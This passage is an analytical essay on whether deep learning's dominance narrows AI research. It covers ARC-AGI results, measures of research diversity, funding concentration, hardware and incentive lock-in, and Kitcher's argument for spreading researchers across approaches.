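Sutton expected computing power to grow because each unit of computation keeps getting cheaper, and that growth will probably continue. Companies can also buy more computing power by spending more, but only up to a point. In a second interview, *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), Patel put investment in AI at about 1 percent of GDP. If that is right, spending 100 times as much would take all of GDP. Cheaper chips could provide the same hundredfold increase in computing power in about 13 years if the cost of computation halved every two years.

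Kaplan and colleagues fitted a curve in 2020 on which a hundredfold increase in computing power reduces an LLM's loss by about 21 percent. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) likewise says that returns diminish, so continued scaling requires exponentially greater resources. However, no formula converts loss into skills, and a 21 percent reduction could enable a model to do a job it would otherwise fail at.

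Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. He told Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research, 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling, and the field is now returning to research, "just with big computers". Companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest, but the supply of text is finite. They have since moved much of their computation to reinforcement learning, which gets little information from each attempt. A model may work through thousands of steps before it receives a single grade, which has to serve as feedback on every step. On this view, computing power is plentiful, and progress is limited by a shortage of ideas for using it well.

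Sutskever's main complaint is that models generalise much worse than people. He compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever says today's models are like the first.

The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that he clarified his remarks two days after its original article, saying that scaling would keep improving models without stalling but that "something important" would still be missing. He has ideas about how to make models learn more efficiently but won't discuss them, and his company has raised money to pursue its own research, so outsiders have to take much of his view on trust. His view also doesn't favour the replacements for deep learning.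 When Patel suggested that one possible improvement might be too hard for a network to learn, Sutskever accused him of lacking faith in deep learning.

### ARC-AGI

Chollet designed his ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, to expose what he saw as deep learning's main weakness, its difficulty with unfamiliar rules. A simple puzzle in the style of the first version might show these three pairs of grids, where a dot is a black square, G is green and Y is yellow.

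```
Example 1                 Example 2                 Example 3
Input      Output         Input      Output         Input      Output
. G G G .  . G G G .      G G G G .  G G G G .      . G . G .  . G . G .
. G . G .  . G Y G .      G . . G .  G Y Y G .      . G . G .  . G . G .
. G G G .  . G G G .      G G G G .  G G G G .      . G G G .  . G G G .
```

The rule is to fill enclosed areas with yellow. The first two examples also fit a different rule, to fill any gap between two green squares in the same row. Example 3 excludes that rule because its shape is open at the top and the gaps stay black. The solver then gets a new input, perhaps a large grid with several irregular shapes, and has to draw the whole output correctly. The next puzzle has a different rule, so knowing this one doesn't help.

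ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same type. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. People can solve all the games.

The table shows how quickly the scores rose. (The harness is the code around the model.)

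| Test | Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | May 2025 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Best model at release | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 99.9% |

Ndea's founders, Chollet and Knoop, also co-founded ARC Prize, which runs the tests. They have no obvious reason to exaggerate what LLMs can do, yet ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls Astra a step change in the capabilities of leading models.

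The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI had already pointed out this difference in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning. So some of the failures in early 2026 probably happened because the models lost their earlier reasoning, not because they couldn't work out the rules.

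The Standard harness is the fairer basis for measuring progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* compares the two models on that basis, with Astra at 62.7 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8 percent. This is a very large improvement between two models from the same company. Some press coverage compared Sol's 7.8 percent with 99.9 percent for Astra, but the article points out that those scores came from different harnesses.

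These results show that a system trained by gradient descent can work out unfamiliar rules from little experience. They don't show that Astra has artificial general intelligence (AGI), which ARC Prize defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, whereas the same action in a real workplace can have different results on different days. Before any model did well, ARC Prize had said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it hasn't changed its standard in response to these results.

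### Program writing and search

Critics of deep learning can argue that these gains came from something else, such as program writing. ARC Prize (2026) reported that the first milestone prize for open-source entries to ARC-AGI-3 went to a hybrid system, a small LLM that plays by writing and running Python. Astra also wrote programs in a separate test that let it execute code. For tu93, it wrote one program to navigate the maze, others to handle combat and patrols, and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened.

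But that was a separate test. In the Standard harness, Astra wrote its notes in a shorthand it made up for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms. Chollet may have been right that solving unfamiliar problems takes something like a program, but the evidence goes against the further claim that a neural network can't produce one unless engineers attach a symbolic system to it.

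Astra's predictions also count against Sutton's claim to Patel in September 2025 that LLMs make no real prediction of what will happen next and don't change when events turn out differently. A year later, Astra was checking its model of a game against the results of its moves and using what it learned to plan. It did this in its notes and code, without changing its weights, so it doesn't meet Sutton's demand for systems that keep learning after release.

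Another objection is that the models search through many possibilities when they answer. This is a good argument against the view that training ever larger networks to predict text would be enough, but not against the bitter lesson, which recommends search. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, attributes the recent improvement in LLMs to better algorithms as well as scaling, so the third premise is true only if "deep learning" includes the changes that researchers keep making to it.

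The complaint about heavy computation is stronger. Astra's 99.9 percent run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted and $5 more per game completed, so the same money would pay people to complete more than a thousand games. Most of that payment was for their time. The energy a brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity.

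Longer reasoning didn't always cost more. In the Standard harness, Astra cost $49,791 and scored 35.2 percent with no extended reasoning, but cost $26,098 and scored 62.7 percent at the highest reasoning setting. A model that can work out how a game works probably spends less on pointless moves.

### Sample efficiency

Before the launch of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected AI systems to need many more actions than people to learn a game, even when they eventually solved it. It had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize acknowledges that its expectation was wrong. Models that try moves by brute force need many more actions, but the best models now tend to play about as efficiently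 as people once they understand the rules.

Astra has therefore caught up with people in one sense of sample efficiency, since it needs as little experience of a new game as an ordinary person does. But the count of actions leaves out everything a model learned before the game began. The ARC-AGI results don't show any narrowing of the gap between the amount of text an LLM trains on and the amount a person reads, which is the gap Flapping Airplanes wants to close.

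Which kind of data efficiency matters depends on the use. A company that wants a model to learn its accounting software cares about how quickly the model learns on the job, not how much text it was trained on beforehand. A scientist who studies a rare disease may have no large collection of related data for any model to learn from, so a method that needed less data from the start would be valuable.

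It is also hard to know how unfamiliar the games were. Sutskever thinks companies often design training tasks with popular tests in mind, without necessarily meaning to cheat. The games that count towards the score aren't public, but other ARC-AGI-3 games are, so a developer could train on something similar. Such practice could explain part of the improvement, though it would less easily explain such strong results on games with different rules.

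### The record of predicted limits

People have repeatedly been wrong about what neural networks could not do, most recently with Astra. Minsky and Papert had earlier guessed wrong about deeper networks. Even Sutton, who had spent his career on learning systems, told Patel he was surprised by how well neural networks handle language.

This record should make people suspicious of the next such prediction, but it isn't a fair sample. It overrepresents predictions tied to a specific test, such as ARC-AGI, because those can be publicly proved wrong. Sutskever hasn't said which test would show that his "something important" was no longer missing, so his claim can't be proved wrong in the same way. Optimists have a poor record too, as the Navy's hopes for the perceptron and Lenat's for Cyc show.

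A prediction can also be correct about one design and misleading about the field. Minsky and Papert's theorems are still true of single-layer networks, but researchers moved on to deeper ones. Something similar may have happened with LLMs. Sutskever was right that companies would need more than next-word prediction on a limited supply of text. They have been adding reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, but they still use neural networks and gradient descent.

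This ambiguity affects the best-known survey on the subject, published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional body for AI researchers. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* reports that 76 percent of the researchers thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* applied the finding to language models specifically, but the survey's wording covers every current approach.

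AAAI (2025) received 475 responses. Two thirds of the respondents worked mainly in academia, 19 percent were in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. About 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent answered those on robots and other embodied systems. The 76 percent is therefore a share of the people who answered that question, who may have been far fewer than 475. If as few people answered it as answered the questions on embodied AI, the figure would represent only about 110 people.

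The results of 2026 don't show that the majority was wrong, because the question had no deadline and a respondent could say that the newest reasoning models go beyond the "current approaches" of early 2025. Anyone who counted those models as ordinary scaling should now be less confident in the majority's answer. Asked a related question about the smallest share of symbolic techniques that human-level reasoning would require, 61.8 percent of those who answered said at least half. It was never clear how to measure such a share, and the answer looks weaker now that LLMs have written gold-medal olympiad proofs without a formal checker.

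Majority opinion among experts is a weak guide to general intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that no expert has a track record of predicting it, because it hasn't happened yet. The median forecast in a survey of AI researchers moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023, and asking about a different definition shifted the median by more than 69 years.

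### Whether other work is wasted

The premises have mostly held up. General methods have a good record, computing power will probably keep growing, and deep learning has continued to improve as researchers scaled and changed it. That justifies making deep learning the largest bet, but it is much weaker support for the conclusion that other work is mostly wasted.

Sutton wrote that time spent on one approach is time not spent on the other. This is true, but diminishing returns make the sacrifice small. On the 2020 curve, a developer who gave up 10 percent of the computing power for a training run would raise the model's loss by about 0.5 percent. An alternative with even a modest chance of a large improvement would be worth that. The calculation leaves out researchers' time, which may be scarcer than chips, and a company that is racing its rivals may not want to fall behind at all. These are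 reasons for a particular company to concentrate on deep learning, but they don't show that the whole field should.

Timing is also a problem. In the late 1990s, someone who funded only the method with the best recent results might well have chosen support vector machines. The bitter lesson wouldn't have helped much, because nobody had yet seen how far neural networks would scale. If everyone had funded research that way, there might have been no one left to try a deep network when ImageNet and cheap graphics processors arrived.

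## How far AI research has narrowed, and why

Several studies have tried to measure how narrow AI research has become. Most find that it has become more concentrated or that its diversity has stopped growing. But these studies measure topics rather than approaches.

### Measuring diversity

Diversity has three parts. Variety is the number of approaches in a field, balance is how evenly researchers are spread across those approaches, and disparity is how much the approaches differ.

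The usual measure of balance is the Herfindahl concentration index, which adds up the squares of each approach's share of the research. The result is the chance that two papers picked at random use the same approach. With four approaches at 25 percent each, the index is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. If one approach has 85 percent and the other three have 5 percent each, the index rises to 0.73, even though there are still four approaches.

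Entropy runs in the opposite direction, so a higher number means more diversity:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of approach $i$. Four equal shares give 2 bits, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to find out which approach a random paper uses. The lopsided field gives about 0.85 bits, since "Is it the dominant one?" usually settles the matter.

Both numbers are the same whether the four approaches are nearly identical or very different. The Rao-Stirling measure includes this disparity by taking the average distance between two randomly chosen papers. Suppose four equally popular approaches are all variants of the transformer, at a distance of 0.1 from each other on a scale from 0 to 1. Two random papers use different variants three quarters of the time, so the measure is 0.75 × 0.1, or 0.075. If the four were deep learning, program synthesis, active inference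 and expert systems, at a distance of 0.8 from each other, the measure would be 0.6, but the concentration index would still be 0.25.

### AI papers up to 2020

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, applied measures of this kind to arXiv, the website where AI researchers post papers before peer review. They downloaded 1.84 million articles dated April 1986 to August 2020. They counted as AI papers everything in four AI and machine-learning categories, about 89,000 papers, plus papers from other categories that used the same technical terms unusually often.

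They then ran a topic model on the abstracts. The model links words that occur in the same abstracts and groups closely linked words into clusters. "Items", "recommendation" and "recommender" form one cluster, and the terms of particle swarm optimisation, a search method, form another. After removing generic clusters, the researchers had about 560 topics and described each paper as a mixture of them. They measured the distance between two topics by how often both occur in the same paper.

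Klinger and colleagues calculated three measures, balance, Rao-Stirling and Weitzman, each in three versions. The Weitzman measure adds up the distances between topics regardless of each topic's share of the research, so a field can score well on it by having many unusual topics that hardly anyone studies.

Balance and the Rao-Stirling measure rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017. Weitzman diversity grew earlier and then levelled off too. The general pattern held with a different way of selecting AI papers, with another topic model, and with the same number of papers from every year. Some of these versions showed a decline at the end.

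By these measures, AI research was more diverse in 2020 than in 2012, although the study's title suggests otherwise. This is probably because deep learning spread into new uses. A neural network that finds tumours and one that translates Finnish belong to different topics, although both are trained by gradient descent. Topic diversity can therefore rise while the diversity of approaches falls. Another result in the study comes closer to measuring approaches. Topics typical of the category that leans towards symbolic methods declined, and statistical methods outside deep learning declined slightly.

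Relative to other participants, companies were about ten times as active in AI research as in the rest of arXiv. Klinger and colleagues compared repeated samples of 1,000 papers with company authors and 1,000 without. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. They focused more on language, vision, recommendation systems and the infrastructure for large networks, and less on health and ethics.

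The comparison between individual organisations is weaker. For 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers each, the researchers estimated the effect of being a company, allowing for the number of papers and the year. All twelve estimates for balance and Rao-Stirling were negative, but only three were more than two standard errors from zero. Universities including MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were also among the narrowest organisations, so elite status may matter as much as being a company.

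Company papers received 26.5 citations on average, against 13.6 for the others. They still received about twice as many after Klinger and colleagues adjusted for year, topic and the size of the collaboration. That fits the idea that companies steer the field, but it could also mean that they hire good researchers. The study is descriptive, so it can't separate these two explanations.

It also measures shares of papers. If an approach falls from 10 percent to 5 percent while the field quadruples, twice as many people may be working on it as before. This matters because 60 percent of the AI papers appeared after 2018. The measure also leaves out unpublished work. According to Gill, David Danks of the University of California San Diego warned a 2023 panel that paper counts understate the dominance of neural networks, since much industry research never reaches a journal or conference.

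### Measurements since ChatGPT

Klinger and colleagues' data end more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 2015 to 2025 and uses the full text of 2.5 million papers, about 440,000 of them in computer science. It measures how much the vocabulary of two random papers differs, from 0 for identical word frequencies to 1 for no words in common. For example, a paper containing only "network" and "image" in equal parts would be 0.71 away from one containing only "network" and "proof" in equal parts.

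The average distance barely changed in physics and mathematics, but in computer science it fell almost linearly throughout the decade, slightly more slowly after 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues examined the most common terms and concluded that the discipline was converging on deep learning and generative AI. Chatbots didn't start the trend, which began well before researchers could use them to write papers.

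The study covers all of computer science, so the average distance would fall if AI grew relative to databases or cryptography, even if AI itself stayed as varied as ever. Format may also explain part of the decline. In health and life sciences, most of the decline disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases, such as licensing statements. They didn't apply that filter to computer science, where the share of papers that followed a standard order of seven sections rose from 1 to 19 percent.

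*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) avoids the first problem by looking only at AI. It uses keywords extracted from 80,814 papers at five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model", under 4 percent of that year's total. By 2025 there were 3,720, or 19 percent. At ACL, the main conference on language processing, the five largest topics took a growing share of papers, while older specialities such as identifying the intended sense of a word stopped growing or shrank.

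New topics appeared at the same time, mostly within the dominant approaches. Some of the ideas behind the new laboratories still appeared in very few papers. In 2025, "world model" was a keyword of just 40 papers, or 0.2 percent, though that count would miss papers that use other terms for the same idea. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) also finds that some topics have lost popularity and suggests that deep learning has overshadowed other topics.

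None of these studies sorts papers by approach, so the 81 percent of conference papers without a language-model keyword could be nearly all deep learning or could include a good deal of symbolic work. There is fairly good evidence that research has concentrated on certain topics, but the evidence on approaches is indirect and comes partly from how funding is distributed.

### The funding gap

Radical Ventures estimated in 2026 that the frontier laboratories had raised nearly $400 billion in total, compared with $15 billion for the new laboratories pursuing general intelligence. That is about 27 times as much. If these two groups were the whole field, its concentration index would be 0.93.

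The comparison exaggerates the gap in research spending, because frontier laboratories also spend their money on serving hundreds of millions of customers. But it understates the gap between approaches, because most of the $15 billion went to companies that train neural networks by gradient descent, as AMI Labs does. Flapping Airplanes, which might replace gradient descent, has raised less than 0.05% of the frontier total.

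The new laboratories are well funded in absolute terms. They already have almost three times the $5.3 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic together raised between OpenAI's founding in 2015 and the release of ChatGPT. But that money gives them less of an advantage than it would have then, because a rival now has to match much larger models.

### Increasing returns

A technology has increasing returns when each use of it makes the next use more attractive. The economist W. Brian Arthur, on whose work Klinger and colleagues draw, studied the consequences using a model in which an urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. Each ball can stand for a research project, and each draw for a newcomer who copies the approach of a random project.

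If the first ball is red, the urn holds two red and one blue, and the chance of red on the next draw is two thirds. After a second red, it is three quarters. The first three draws are all red one time in four, and the urn is then 80 percent red, even though red was never better than blue.

In this version blue always keeps some share, and the size of that share depends on early luck. Complete lock-in requires stronger feedback. Suppose popularity brings better software as well as more people to copy, so the odds depend on the squares of the numbers. With two red and one blue, the chance of drawing red next is now 4 in 5. With three red and one blue, it is 9 in 10, and there is a 68 percent chance that nobody will ever draw blue again.

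Deep learning's popularity reinforces itself in several ways. The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* notes that Google and Facebook maintain the most popular deep learning software. Engineers who learn that software are easier to hire for the next deep learning project. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that the current approach has a first-mover advantage in skills and capital, and that switching to another could strand companies' existing investments.

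Researchers also give up more by leaving a familiar method when they become more productive with it. If a week's work on that method used to produce one result and now produces two, a week spent on an unfamiliar method means giving up two results. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) warns that AI could deepen lock-in across the sciences in this way, because most researchers use it to work faster within existing frameworks. But AI can also make leaving easier, for instance when coding agents write symbolic solvers.

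The urn model leaves out merit, which is a serious omission. Symbolic AI had most of the money and students in 1970, and with the stronger feedback it would almost certainly have kept them. It lost them because neural networks eventually gave better results. So lock-in has been reversible in AI, at least when much less capital depended on the leading approach than does now.

### The hardware lottery

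In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than other ideas. This can happen because new chips are expensive to develop. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. The investment pays off only if people use the chip for more than three years after that. Chip designers therefore concentrate on operations that already have a large market, which today means the matrix multiplications in neural networks.

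An inventor with a different method has to use chips designed for another purpose. Suppose the method needs a fifth as many operations as a transformer but reaches 2 percent of a GPU's peak speed, while the transformer reaches 40 percent. The new method will then take four times as long to run. The inventor will test it on smaller problems and report weaker results, and no chip company will see a reason to support it.

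Hooker's recent example is capsule networks, image-recognition networks that keep track of how the parts of an object fit together. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but extremely slowly on GPUs and other specialised chips. Since capsule networks are neural networks, the hardware lottery can hold back changes within deep learning as well as replacements for it.

Until the mid-1990s most AI researchers used Lisp and Prolog, languages well suited to logical rules but awkward for neural networks. Several special computers of the 1980s were also built for logic programs. GPUs then greatly reduced the number of processors needed to train neural networks. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same job with two cores and four GPUs.

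Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Predictions about which ideas the hardware will hold back can also be wrong. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that chips optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, but Inception's diffusion models are themselves transformers and run fast on standard chips. The same paper notes that the hardware lottery speeds up progress on ideas that do suit the hardware. Researchers also have some influence over hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write software for chips still in development, which gives manufacturers a reason to finish them.

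The lottery probably matters little for small experiments. AXIOM and Monty don't need much computing power at their present size. It would start to matter if someone tried to make them a thousand times larger.

### Why nobody pays for second best

The economist Daron Acemoglu modelled researchers who can either improve the dominant technology or keep a second-best one alive. In his model, researchers have strong incentives to choose the dominant one, even when society would benefit from having both. Kortum (2012) illustrates this with electric cars in *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"*. An inventor who improved the batteries before many people drove electric cars would earn little at first, and by the time the market was large, someone else would probably have a better battery.

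A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose an improvement to either technology earns $10 million a year once people use that technology, and each year there is a 20 percent chance that a better version replaces it. An improvement to the dominant technology earns money for five years on average, or $50 million. If everyone is certain to switch to the alternative in ten years, an improvement made to the alternative today has only an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) of still being the best version when they switch, so its expected earnings are about $5 million. Society may gain far more than that, because later versions build on the early one, but the inventor doesn't get paid for them.

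This result depends on other people improving the alternative during those ten years. If the inventor is the only one working on it, nobody will displace the invention before the market arrives, and the remaining obstacle is the ten-year wait for revenue. Companies can also partly avoid the problem. An investor in AMI Labs owns a share of everything the company will invent, including the versions that displace its early ones. That may be one reason why private money has reached the new laboratories. Acemoglu's model allows for some investment in alternatives but predicts that there will be too little.

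### Careers and citations

Researchers also consider jobs, grants and recognition when choosing topics, and these tend to reward work on the leading approach. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told the 2023 panel that people naturally follow trends and that feedback from funding agencies then inflates the bubble. Danks recalled that for some years major AI conferences would not have invited a researcher without a paper on neural networks, though he had just attended one with a much more varied programme.

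Companies can pay more than universities, and the OECD essay cites evidence that they have drawn researchers out of academic work. Those who stay have reasons to collaborate with companies. In Klinger and colleagues' data, the ten universities that collaborated most with companies averaged 23 citations per AI paper, while universities below the top 500 averaged 10. This may be because good universities attract company partners, but a young academic could easily conclude that working with companies leads to more citations.

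Khanbayov and Kurban go further and suggest that researchers choose topics that are less than about three years old, have recently grown at least 2.5-fold in a year and have already appeared at several conferences. When they tested a version of this rule on 2022 data, 27 percent of the topics it selected went on to triple, twice the rate among all the topics they tracked. A student who wants citations could reasonably follow the rule. But if every student did, the topics would grow because the rule had selected them, and no student would return to an older idea that deserved a second look, because the rule excludes it.

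A method's popularity then affects how good it looks. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) observes that once a method is recognised, more people tune it and adapt it to new uses, which improves its scores. A rival that one doctoral student has tuned for three months will look worse on the same test even if the idea behind it is just as good.

### Chipmakers as investors

Nvidia makes most of the chips for training neural networks. It is also the most active strategic investor in companies that build AI models, and has made more such investments than any venture capital firm, according to Radical Ventures. A new laboratory typically spends well over half its money on computing. If Nvidia invests $100 million in a laboratory that spends $60 million of it on computing, much of the $60 million may return to Nvidia as chip sales, either directly or through a cloud provider. Investing in a company that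 needs few chips doesn't bring Nvidia this extra benefit.

These companies need access to chips as much as they need money. Radical Ventures regards guaranteed computing capacity over several years as the real constraint on them, and says laboratories that secure it could outpace better-funded competitors that don't. A chipmaker can therefore influence which ideas are tested at large scale.

The incentive is real, but no one has measured how much it affects the choice of approach. The published evidence here doesn't show that Nvidia has turned down a promising company because its method used too little computation. Nvidia also has reasons to back many different ideas, since it will sell chips to whichever one succeeds, as long as it runs on GPUs. And a laboratory that needs few chips can get by with less money.

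### Converging on what works

These mechanisms could all operate even if deep learning were no better than its rivals. The simpler explanation is that researchers have converged on it because it works. Google DeepMind's paper reports no alternative, mature or early-stage, that comes close to the current approach. The OECD essay concedes that concentration may make research more efficient by keeping people out of dead ends.

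The timing supports this explanation for deep learning's rise. Researchers moved to deep networks after AlexNet's result in 2012, and papers on language models surged after ChatGPT had shown what those models could do. If fashion had driven these shifts, the papers should have come before the results. The founders of new laboratories provide further evidence, because they had the money and freedom to try almost anything and most of them kept neural networks and gradient descent. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, since many of the founders had spent their careers on deep learning. More than 40 of them came from Google DeepMind alone.

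An approach can win on merit and later stay dominant through lock-in, when something better becomes possible but nobody has developed it far enough to show that it is better. Benchmark scores can't distinguish merit from lock-in, because they reflect the effort behind each method as well as its quality.

A fairer test would give two methods the same tuning budget, equally skilled engineers and hardware suited to each, and then track how fast each one improves. If the neglected method closes the gap when given equal support, much of the gap was due to neglect. If it stays behind or stops improving early, researchers were right to leave it. New hardware can provide a natural version of this experiment. Sometimes a chip developed for another purpose runs an unpopular method efficiently, as GPUs did with neural networks. If hardware was holding the method back, it should then catch up.

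Researchers' private opinions would also help explain why the field has converged on deep learning. If most of them work on it because they think it is the most promising approach, convergence reflects their judgement, which may be mistaken. Incentives are the better explanation if many would rather work on something else but expect to lose grants, jobs or computing time. AAAI's 2025 survey doesn't settle this, because a person can doubt that scaling will produce general intelligence and still think deep learning is the best thing to work on. A better survey would ask researchers what they work on now and what they would choose if their funding were guaranteed for ten years.

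## The case for spreading effort across approaches

If all researchers choose the approach they think most likely to work, and they agree on which one that is, nobody will work on anything else. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) argued that this can be a mistake for the field even when every researcher has judged the evidence correctly.

Kitcher, a philosopher of science, imagined chemists in 1787 choosing between Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry and the older theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Suppose the evidence favoured phlogiston by 51 to 49 until noon, when an experiment reversed the odds. Perfectly rational chemists would all switch theories that afternoon. Kitcher thought that with evidence that close, the community should instead have people working on both. He also cited continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists seemed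 to have shown that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory, which later proved correct.

The argument is about what people work on, which can differ from the approach they think is most promising. A researcher can think deep learning is the best bet and still do more good by working on program synthesis, because so few others work on it.

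### A worked example

Suppose 100 researchers share a goal and can pursue it by approach A or approach B. With unlimited effort, A would have an 80 percent chance of succeeding and B a 30 percent chance. With $n$ people on A and $m$ on B, the chances are

$$P_A = 0.8\,(1 - e^{-n/20}) \qquad P_B = 0.3\,(1 - e^{-m/20})$$

This curve, one of the two kinds that Kitcher considered, has diminishing returns. The first 20 people on A raise its chance of success from 0 to 51 percent, and the next 20 raise it only to 69 percent.

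With all 100 people on A, the chance of success is 79 percent. If 30 of them move to B, A's chance drops only to 78 percent, and B now has a 23 percent chance. If the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83 percent.

The split helps because the last people on A contribute almost nothing. The hundredth person raises A's chance of success by 0.03 percentage points. The first person on B gives B a 1.5 percent chance of success, which matters only if A fails. A fails about one time in five, so that person adds about 0.3 points to the overall chance of success, about ten times as much as the hundredth person on A.

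| People on A and B | Diminishing returns only | If A needs at least 90 people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 79% | 79% |
| 90 and 10 | 82% | 82% |
| 70 and 30 | 83% | 23% |
| 50 and 50 | 81% | 28% |

With diminishing returns, the best split is about 72 to 28, but it doesn't need to be exact, since even an equal split does better than putting everyone on A. Under the same assumptions, assigning at least one researcher to B is worthwhile as long as B's chance of success with unlimited effort is above about 3 percent.

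### When splitting makes things worse

Changing one premise can reverse the result. If A doesn't work at all with fewer than 90 people, the 70/30 split wastes the 70 people on A and leaves only B's 23 percent. A should then get its 90 people first, and the other ten can still usefully work on B. If B also needed 20 people to work at all, there would be too few researchers for both, and all of them should work on A.

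Kitcher's other curve replaces this threshold with a more gradual rise. Progress starts slowly, speeds up once enough people have joined, and levels off as the approach becomes saturated. If both approaches follow that curve and need 90 people to reach their full potential, the 70/30 split gives a 72 percent chance of success, compared with 80 percent if everyone works on A.

The evidence on scaling supports both kinds of curve. On the curve that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020, halving the computing power for a training run raises a language model's loss by only about 3.5 percent, which is a clear case of diminishing returns. But if the bet on scaling is right, a small loss of computing power could leave a company's model without an important ability. A company also can't combine two half-size models into a full-size one.

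However, the threshold applies to each training run, not to the field as a whole. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each train their own large models, so funding another similar laboratory doesn't help any of them reach the necessary scale, and the money might do more good elsewhere. This argument gets weaker if the necessary scale keeps rising, because a company that can afford it now may not be able to later.

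### Approaches that fail together

The gain from splitting also depends on how likely the approaches are to fail for the same reason. Kitcher assumed that at most one method could work, which he said was only to simplify the algebra. The assumption makes the benefit look much larger but doesn't change the direction of his result. Suppose approach A has a 60 percent chance of success with unlimited effort and approach B has a 30 percent chance. Putting everyone on A gives a 60 percent chance of success. Splitting researchers 70/30 between A and B raises this to 81 percent if at most one approach can work, but only to 68 percent if their chances of success are independent.

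Approaches to AI may well not be independent. Suppose that, in the original example, there is a 10 percent chance of an obstacle that would defeat both A and B, while the overall chance that each works stays the same. The 70/30 split then succeeds 81 percent of the time, so it loses more than half of its advantage. If B could never work unless A could, the split would succeed 78 percent of the time, slightly less often than putting everyone on A would.

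AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and Inception all rely on neural networks, so anything that limits neural networks in general would probably limit all three. Funding them provides less insurance than funding three unrelated ideas with the same prospects. But an unrelated idea isn't always a better investment. If B were independent of A but had only a 10 percent chance with unlimited effort, the best possible split would succeed 80 percent of the time, compared with the 81 percent when B is more promising but shares a weakness with A.

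### Whether researchers would spread out by themselves

Kitcher suggested that ambition could produce a sensible division of labour without anyone planning it. Suppose success earns a prize, and everyone on a successful approach is equally likely to win it. If all 100 people work on A, each has a 0.8 percent chance of winning, but the first person to move to B would have a 1.5 percent chance. People would keep moving until nobody gained by switching, which in the worked example happens with 81 on A and 19 on B. This split gives an 82.5 percent chance of success, very close to the best possible.

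The mechanism fails if B needs a minimum number of people, because nobody gains by moving alone. Kitcher's remedy was the laboratory director, who can move a whole group at once. If B needs ten people and a director brings ten, each of them has a 1.2 percent chance of winning, which is better than staying with A. New AI laboratories can also solve this problem, since an investor can fund a whole team without waiting for researchers to leave the dominant approach one by one.

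The philosopher Michael Strevens developed the idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), using science's existing priority rule, which gives all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He explained the rule as a way of allocating effort among research programmes for the benefit of society. He compared it with a scheme called Marge, which rewards people for how much they add to their project's chance of success. In the worked example, Marge would put about 60 people on A. Strevens argued that the priority rule attracts more people to the most promising project than Marge does, and that this brings the distribution closer to the best one.

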